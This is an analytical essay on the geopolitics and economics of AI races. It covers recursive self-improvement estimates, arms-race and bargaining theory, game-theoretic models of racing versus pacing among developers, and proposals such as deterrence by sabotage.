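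In these equations, the gap between two otherwise identical countries shrinks as long as s is below a + k, which is 0.8 here. With s at 0.25, a lead of 2 units falls to about 0.1 in five years, while both countries' levels keep rising. Feedback could therefore make the race unstable without giving either side a lasting lead, and so without creating much of a preventive motive.

This result assumes that both countries benefit from the feedback and that the one behind can always respond. If only one country has an s of 0.25, the race still levels off, but at about 23 units for that country and 16 for its rival. The rival would have a reason to act before the gap opened, even though the race is stable in Richardson's sense.

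AI also makes cost less of a restraint, because AI companies can sell access to their models and spend the revenue on more chips, whereas navies only cost money. Investors have paid for much of the expansion so far, but better models also help attract investors.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a stricter condition than Richardson's for an unstable race, because it requires the growth rate to keep rising, while his requires only that arms grow without limit.

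The model has a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each trip round the loop produces a larger gain than the last if the three effects multiplied together come to more than one, and a smaller gain if they come to less than one.

The return to research is how much research effort improves algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year and research effort triples each year, which gives a return of about one. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort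 by about 15 per cent.

The economists roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about fourfold, which is 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. The economists think the staff probably overestimated the gain.

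At 9 per cent a point, an initial tripling of efficiency would make research effort about 1.9 times as large, which would eventually multiply efficiency by another 1.9. The next two rounds would multiply it by 1.4 and then 1.2. The gains would eventually die out, but by then efficiency would have risen roughly twelvefold, including the original tripling. Feedback can therefore speed up a race a great deal even when it is too weak to sustain itself.

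The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold depends on uncertain inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, and a survey of technical workers found productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' method to different combinations of these two inputs, keeping everything else the same.

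| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain over 16 points | Three effects multiplied together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds one. But the recent gain could be higher than the average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

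### Signs of feedback inside the companies

AI systems are doing more AI research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means that the model can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. It based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

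Spending at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

These figures measure how much AI the companies use, but not how much it speeds up their progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index is a better guide to speed, and it has been rising fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency and increasing training computing power four- to fivefold each year would add 16 to 18 points a year even if AI did none of the research. So there is no sign yet in the index that feedback is accelerating progress.

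That doesn't rule out the feedback. Models released in the summer of 2026 came largely from research done earlier, when AI led much less of the work. Feedback could also be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, for example if human researchers are finding it harder to come up with new ideas.

The parts of research that AI speeds up least may also limit progress. If AI made 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would be only about 3.6 times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments are another bottleneck, because they need chips. By one estimate, they used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, so a million extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

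Such bottlenecks could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may get much better at research with easily checked answers, such as writing faster code, before it improves at messier work. A spurt could still be dangerous, because a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's programme will not know whether the acceleration is about to end.

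### Is there a level at which more AI stops mattering?

The superpowers could stop adding missile launchers partly because extra warheads could have destroyed little more. No one has identified a similar saturation point for AI.

The capability each side needs keeps rising as its rival's improves. Unlike cities, computer networks can become harder to attack when a rival improves its technology. If both sides use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software, a model good enough to break into the rival's systems this year may be useless next year. Companies face the same problem, because customers compare each model with the best one available.

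Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives a different reason to think that the race could matter less than its participants fear. Fearon argues that whoever builds advanced AI first would still be exposed to nuclear retaliation, and so could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Governments may believe instead that the winner will dominate everyone else.

He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By this reasoning, even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not enable either the United States or China to conquer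 the other.

To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a reliable way to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Suppose a disarming attack requires 1,000 independent steps to succeed. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the attack succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. AI might raise each chance to 99.99 per cent, and the attack would then succeed 90 per cent of the time. That still leaves a one in ten chance of losing cities, and no one could be confident of that estimate without a realistic test.

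A perfect missile shield might not help either, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI has much less reason to start a preventive war. But his argument does not show that the race would be stable in other respects. He accepts that AI could weaken a country's second-strike capability as currently deployed, and that restoring it could involve more qualitative and quantitative arms racing.

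A state could also gain a great deal without conquering a nuclear power. Fearon says that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize less vital territory, and he considers whether better targeting would help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to expose themselves when they cross ground. But a temporary advantage could be enough for a government that wants a single territory, such as Taiwan.

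Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions hold in order to examine the case for racing, but Fearon gives reasons to doubt that the second could be met.

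Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Fearon about the danger of a preventive strike. They think a government might attack a rival's data centres with conventional or cyber weapons if it expected the war to stay limited. This is a serious objection to relying on nuclear deterrence, because a threat to destroy cities over a damaged data centre is not very credible. But it doesn't refute Fearon, since a government that accepted his argument would have less to gain from the attack.

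A more difficult problem is that governments may not accept Fearon's argument. Brundage shares Mueller's worry that a mistaken belief could lead to an attack, and then the argument would be correct but would not prevent the war. It could still help if leaders heard it before a crisis and made their nuclear forces secure enough that they did not have to trust a theory.

### Would a faster race be safer?

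Sarah Kreps, the political scientist whose chapter opens the volume, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives. Governments cannot count a rival's algorithms as they can count missiles, so they may assume the worst. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She therefore argues that moving through it quickly could be safer, provided governments and leading companies can roughly follow one another's progress. They might do this by tracking computing power and energy use, or by publishing test results.

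Kreps also expects advanced AI to help once it arrives. A government could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might lead to war. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might come to share a view of which actions were too risky.

Brundage regards speed itself as destabilising, partly because it leads developers to cut corners. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas in 2023 companies sometimes held models back for months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if competitors weakened theirs.

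He also worries about how little time governments would have. The Cold War rivals needed many years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways to talk to each other. With AI, the strategic situation might change within weeks or months. Automated military systems could also respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalated before anyone could intervene.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed that advanced AI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to outperform people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. Shortening 20 years to ten would leave much more time to prepare than shortening two years to one.

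Whether a faster transition is safer depends on how much speed adds to the danger in each year. Suppose a slow transition takes ten years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, or about 10 per cent in total. A three-year transition is safer only if its yearly risk is below about 3.3 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, the total would be about 14 per cent. Kreps writes about the length of the dangerous period and Brundage mostly about the danger per year, so both could be right about the part they describe.

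Bargaining theory supports Brundage's view on speed, because a sudden shift in power leaves no time for gradual concessions. Debs and Monteiro's theory supports Kreps's view on visibility, because hidden programmes can lead to mistaken attacks. Together, these theories favour a slow, visible race, whereas Kreps recommends a fast, visible one.

History does not clearly support the idea that more information makes rivalries more stable. Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of the dangers of uncertainty. But American satellites had resolved the worst uncertainty about Soviet missiles by September 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1914 German leaders knew that Russia was building new railways, which gave them a reason to fight sooner. Seeing a rival's progress is reassuring only when it shows that the rival is not about to gain a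 dangerous advantage.

Fearon's chapter also casts doubt on the simulations. He argues that no AI will be able to predict reliably whether two countries will go to war in a particular year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions and too much of the relevant information is missing. Simulations might still help leaders notice a risk they had overlooked, but would be dangerous if leaders treated them as forecasts, especially if each side's simulation predicted that the other would back down.

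### How copying changes the size of a lead

Copying makes it harder for anyone to turn feedback into a permanent advantage. A spy who steals a finished AI model can run it at once on suitable chips, whereas one who stole the plans of the *Dreadnought* still needed a shipyard and several years to build the ship. The thief can also use the model to help with AI research, and so gains part of the feedback too.

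Brundage wrote in 2025 that leading companies were far from being able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. He concluded that even if the United States stayed ahead, other countries would not be far behind, and that computing power would be their main constraint. Theft, distillation and published research could together keep followers within months of the leader even if they discovered little themselves.

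Short leads weaken the preventive motive. Mueller points out that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the difficult research and then focusing on applying it. A Chinese attack on those companies would destroy the work that China hoped to copy. This gives China something to lose from sabotage, though it does not make China content with second place.

However, the same delay can mean a larger gap when progress speeds up. At 14 index points a year, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If feedback doubled the pace, the same delay would leave it 16 points behind, and it would have to halve the delay to stay as close as before. Huntington's argument about frequent innovation had the same weakness.

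Copying may also help less if new algorithms work best with large amounts of computing power, as some research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's computing power, and the follower steals all of the leader's algorithms. If algorithms work equally well at every scale, the leader is still 16 times ahead on the economists' simplest measure of capability. In an extreme version of their model, in which algorithms are useful only up to the level of available computing power, the leader can be up to 256 times ahead. Export controls on chips would then preserve much of the American lead even if the companies had poor security.

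Followers would also lose access if the leader kept its best models for internal research. They could not query those models to distil them, and might learn what the models could do only from their successors. The Chinese government would then have less to copy and know less about how far behind it was. This seems more likely to give it a motive for preventive action than the present competition, in which rivals can test most leading models soon after release.

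Brundage wants the United States and China to agree on minimum security protections for their most capable systems, partly to keep those systems from terrorists and criminals. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons than about one great power conquering another. Stronger protections would give societies more time to prepare for such misuse, but they would also lengthen the leader's advantage over its main rival. Governments that adopted them might have to offer that rival some other assurance that it would not fall permanently behind.

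## When do models of AI races predict restraint rather than racing?

Most models of AI races predict restraint only if developers believe racing could cause a disaster that would ruin them too, and if each expects its rival to slow down. When developers think the risk is low, they race because they consider the extra profit worth the danger. When they think it is very high, a developer that is ahead may slow down even if its rival keeps racing. At intermediate levels of perceived risk, the same two developers could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

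### Profit against the risk of disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calculates the boundaries between these outcomes. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). As safety research and institutions improve, the level of capability that is safe to build rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A firm that keeps to this safety threshold is pacing. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold, but once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard is the rate at which such a disaster occurs, so 0.03 means roughly a 3 per cent chance per year.

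Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Their profits grow by α − β a year if both race, but by only g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) a year in growth, and in return it removes the hazard. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing if

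effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as it has when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

Suppose that α − β is 0.04, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at 6 per cent a year. Profits then grow by 4 per cent a year if both firms race and 2 per cent if both pace. Pacing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 times the current year's profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.04 + 0.03), or 20 times the current year's profit, if the hazard is 3 per cent, and about 33 times if it is 1 per cent. Racing and pacing are worth the same if the hazard is 2 per cent.

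Below that cutoff, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either could do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Racing is still dangerous, since a hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to about a 39 per cent chance of a disaster within 50 years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

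### Why firms may race when both would rather not

A firm cannot get the benefits of joint pacing by slowing down alone. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so if two firms are level and only one slows down, it falls behind without making anyone safer.

A firm that is already ahead can reduce the danger on its own by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. Slowing from full speed to g lowers its growth by (1 − g)α a year. It loses more than it would under joint pacing, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its profits. Against a rival that always races, a leader has a reason to slow down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. Up to that point, constant racing by both firms is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

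If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the upper cutoff is 5 per cent.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 33 | Racing |
| 3% | 25 | 20 | Either racing or pacing |
| 6% | 25 | 12.5 | Pacing |

At 3 per cent, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. If α were 0.05 and β were 0.01, the lower cutoff would stay at 2 per cent but the upper one would fall to 2.5 per cent, so constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at 3 per cent.

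The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so firms can get stuck in a mutually harmful race over a wider range of risks when each firm's progress hurts the other more. If falling behind harms states more than companies, states are probably more likely to get stuck in such a race.

Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But one mistaken accusation would end the deal. Fudenberg and Koh also find a gentler equilibrium in which the firms respond only to their current positions. In this equilibrium, a leader near the safety threshold may slow down or pause until its rival catches up, and then both pace.

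Pacing is harder to start once capability is far above the threshold. Two firms that are level would have to pause until safety caught up, and throughout the pause they would face the hazard without any growth in profits. With a yearly hazard of 3 per cent, the firms in the example would be willing to pause for up to about five years. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would prefer to race. Firms can therefore wait so long to slow down that it is no longer worthwhile, even if the yearly hazard has not changed.

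Faster safety research helps because firms give up less by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff would fall from 2 to 0.8 per cent, and the firms could sustain pacing even at a hazard of 1 per cent. The upper cutoff would fall to 2 per cent. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, the firms could still race when safety research is almost as fast as development, because racing would then put them ahead of safety only slowly.

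### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they have released. When Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it, a firm can race in secret during that time. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close. A longer delay makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting.

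With the numbers above and a hazard of 3 per cent, joint pacing would survive a delay of up to about nine years. At 2.1 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit would be only about ten months. These figures assume that a year of racing adds only 10 per cent to a firm's profits when its rival stands still. If all the yearly rates were ten times higher, which may suit AI better, the limits would fall to about 11 months and one month. Hidden progress therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing or when the industry changes quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

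More openness does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and cannot restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, they do not race indefinitely once the danger is great enough. But they may stop later than both would like. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, both would be better off stopping when the hazard reached 4 per cent. They would continue until it reached 10 per cent, because if one stopped earlier, the other would still gain 10 per cent a year by continuing alone.

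If firms are very slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In the simplest version of the model, where both firms would already prefer to stop together, low trust always leads to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make things worse at first, because a firm that would quickly learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

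### Countries that choose whether to accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each make a single choice. Each can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal speed or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

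Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other.

For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 12. When c is 8, a country whose rival goes at normal speed gets 74 by accelerating and 70 by holding back, so it accelerates. When c is 20, it gets only 62 by accelerating, so it holds back. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it accelerates too, because it gets 50 by doing so and only 38 by holding back.

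No harm, however large, would make a country hold back alone in the RAND model, because it suffers the full harm as soon as its rival accelerates. Fudenberg and Koh's model has an upper cutoff because a leader that slows down reduces the danger for a while. A country could also hold back alone in the RAND model if a second accelerating country added to the risk, which Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. If it added another 20 to the harm in the example, a country would get 30 by joining the race and 38 by staying out, and holding back would be best whatever its rival did. Whether these models predict restraint therefore depends largely on whether one side reduces the danger by holding back alone.

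Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. If each has fixed its strategy in advance, neither gains by accelerating alone as long as

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns if it accelerates alone. When AGI seems far away, p is close to one and these earnings matter most, but the final prize and the danger matter more as it approaches. If c is 8 in the example, C must exceed F by about 0.4 for restraint to hold when p is 0.9, but by 4 when p is 0.5. As AGI approaches, restraint therefore gets harder if the prize outweighs the danger and easier if the danger is greater.

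The race to superintelligence belongs in the second group if Katzke and Futerman are right. They call it a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma because they expect racing to bring a high risk of war and loss of control, so each state would prefer to cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. Root is less optimistic in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In the paper's basic game between the United States and China, both countries do best by sabotaging each other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

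The two RAND papers differ on whether repeated play helps sustain restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that it can, if countries care enough about future rewards and can detect cheating. Their result assumes that mutual restraint brings larger interim rewards than mutual acceleration. That may be unrealistic, because companies currently earn more by releasing better models sooner.

### Close races, better information and more rivals

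*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an influential mathematical model of a dangerous AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the same model. Each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting back on safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the risk of disaster. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of one, where e measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

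If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. The leader cannot be more careful, because the second team would then prefer to cut its own safety and win.

Close races are therefore the most dangerous in this model, whereas Huntington thought that equality made rivals safer. The two claims concern different dangers, since equal strength may discourage a state from starting a war but encourage developers to cut corners. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the risk, partly because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. More surprisingly, they found that knowing more about the teams' abilities could also increase the risk.

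In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public knowledge of capabilities was usually safer than each side knowing only its own, except when a small lead was likely to decide the race. Rivals may cut corners when they learn that they are close, but feel less pressure to do so when they learn that they are far apart. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) modelled states that could choose when to deploy a risky technology and learn more about it by waiting.

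*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race as a game of many rounds. In each round, two teams choose between safe and unsafe development, and they share the market in proportion to their speed. Suppose that unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, that the final prize outweighs all other earnings, and that a disaster wipes out only the unsafe team's gains. Two safe teams then earn more per round than two unsafe ones if the chance of disaster is above 33 per cent. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by being unsafe until the chance reaches about 78 per cent. Between these two levels, teams may choose unsafe development even though both would earn more if both were safe.

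Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, found that rewards and penalties between teams could help them escape this problem. Such incentives could lead to over-regulation if used badly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that falling behind also encourages risk-taking. Human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Players were also more likely to choose it again after a round in which both had done so. This fits the idea that expectations can trap rivals in a race, although people playing a simple game may behave differently from companies or governments.

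In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A firm might do this if it expected a rival to build AGI anyway and, facing the danger either way, preferred to have the prize.

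This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk race, in which both firms prefer racing to pacing. It also makes the effects of policy harder to predict. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strong the pressure from rivals might be. It models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined value would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as the common rule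 would require. Most of this difference comes from the race for a commercial prize, and the rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the risk it adds.

The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that the total risk at a given level of research does not depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own risk, the others may do less research in response, but in Gan's calculations the total danger still rises.

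These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of competition so that companies spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and calculates how much companies would have to value being first in order to choose one. The result is not independent evidence that companies value being first that much.

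Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the common pace. Real companies keep much of their research secret and publish the rest after a delay, so copying each other's discoveries has only part of this effect.

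### How much depends on the assumptions

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree on it, but AI developers disagree widely about the danger. If one firm in the earlier example believes the hazard is 3 per cent and the other believes it is 1 per cent, the second will not accept permanent pacing, whatever the first offers. A pause may therefore depend on the most optimistic developer. Better evidence about the risk would make pacing easier to agree on only if it raised the lowest estimates above the cutoff.

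The firms also suffer equally from a disaster. This assumption is reasonable for a loss of control that destroys the whole industry, but less so for an accident that harms only one company's customers. A state might prefer a high risk of shared disaster to a rival's victory. The RAND model could represent this preference by setting B very low, which increases the value of coming first and makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

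In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but safety researchers may need to study the most advanced models, in which case slower development would also slow safety progress. In the example with a 3 per cent hazard, pacing would lose all its advantage if it cut the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.25. But a firm that slowed down could also move staff and chips to safety research, which would make pacing more attractive.

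In Gan's model, if safety does not improve with time, delay only exposes people to the danger for longer, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development. Requiring more safety work reduces the risk, but companies respond by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit. When every company in the model has to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent.

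Fudenberg and Koh's model holds the top speed of development fixed, so it leaves out R&D feedback. If AI doubled the top speed without speeding up safety research, pacing would mean giving up more growth, and the lower cutoff in the example would rise from 2 to 6 per cent a year. If AI doubled both speeds, the cutoff would still rise to 4 per cent, because the gap between them would double. Feedback would therefore make restraint harder unless it also increased the danger of racing enough to compensate.

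AI that speeds up its own development might well increase the danger. Gan's model includes this feedback, so that research with a given amount of computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the 18-month period as at the start. The second half of the progress takes only about three months, and those months account for three-quarters of the risk. A common rule would still slow development greatly, but companies left to themselves would not. However, Gan's companies each choose a single research share for the whole period and cannot respond to one another later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, but their model leaves out feedback. So neither model shows whether the threat of renewed racing could hold rivals back once AI was speeding up its own development.

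### A threshold for incentives, not growth

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs are levels of risk at which firms' incentives change, whereas Richardson's condition and the threshold for self-sustaining AI progress concern growth.

A race can therefore be on the safe side of one threshold and the dangerous side of another. If firms pace forever, the race never levels off and their capabilities grow without limit, but never beyond what is safe. A race that levels off could settle well above the safety threshold, leaving both firms at risk of a disaster every year. Pacing is closer to Huntington's dynamic equilibrium than levelling off is.

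Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs also don't account for preventive war, because neither firm in the model can attack or sabotage the other. Two states might both prefer pacing to racing and still fear what the other would do with a lead. In the equilibrium where firms respond only to their current positions, a leader that starts pacing has to let its rival catch up. A company might accept that to protect its profits, but a state that depends on its lead for security would find it much harder to accept.

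## Can rivals in AI settle on a status quo?

Rivals in AI had not settled on a status quo by late 2026. Several companies had paused some of their work, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about the risks, but none of this limited how far or how fast anyone could develop AI. Analysts have proposed stabilising the rivalry by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, by making attacks on AI projects less attractive, or by signing an agreement that inspectors can verify. Threats work better for enforcing a settlement than for creating one. Protecting projects and reassuring rivals would make war less likely but would not stop the race. An agreement looks most feasible if inspectors can count chips instead of reading code.

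### What would the rivals be accepting?

The Washington Treaty fixed a ratio of battleships, and the superpowers' 1963 understanding kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Rivals in AI could accept a ceiling on capability, a common pace, a ratio of computing power, or rules about military use.

A ceiling on AI capabilities and a slower pace of development would affect the two countries differently. Suppose China is seven months, or about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, behind the United States. Under a ceiling, American companies would reach the limit first and Chinese companies would catch up seven months later. If both countries instead halved their pace, the gap would stay at 8 points, and China would need about 14 months to cover it.

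| What the rivals accept | Effect on the American lead | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on capability | Disappears after seven months | The models |
| Half the present pace | Stays at 8 points, or 14 months | The models, repeatedly |
| Today's ratio of computing power | Probably continues | Chips and data centres |
| Rules on military use | Unchanged | Weapons and their software |

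The two governments could therefore agree that AI is advancing too fast and still disagree about what to do. The United States has reason to prefer that both countries advance at the same pace, while China has reason to prefer a limit on how advanced AI can become.

Both sides would also have to expect the settlement to last. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears worse terms later, so a limit that the leader could break within weeks would not reassure its rival. Limits on things that take years to build, such as chip factories and large data centres, are easier to trust.

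### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers can already stop each other from seizing control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it. If every state expects this, none will make the attempt.

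Sabotage would start small, with spies reading the developers' messages. Hackers or insiders could then quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, states could openly attack data centres' cooling or power systems, then fire missiles at the buildings, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss these steps in advance so that neither mistakes a minor act for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, which left both superpowers open to retaliation.

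Under MAIM, a state would strike before its rival finished the project, while nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy. MAIM leaves states with a motive to attack preventively and relies on rivals knowing this well enough to avoid provoking them.

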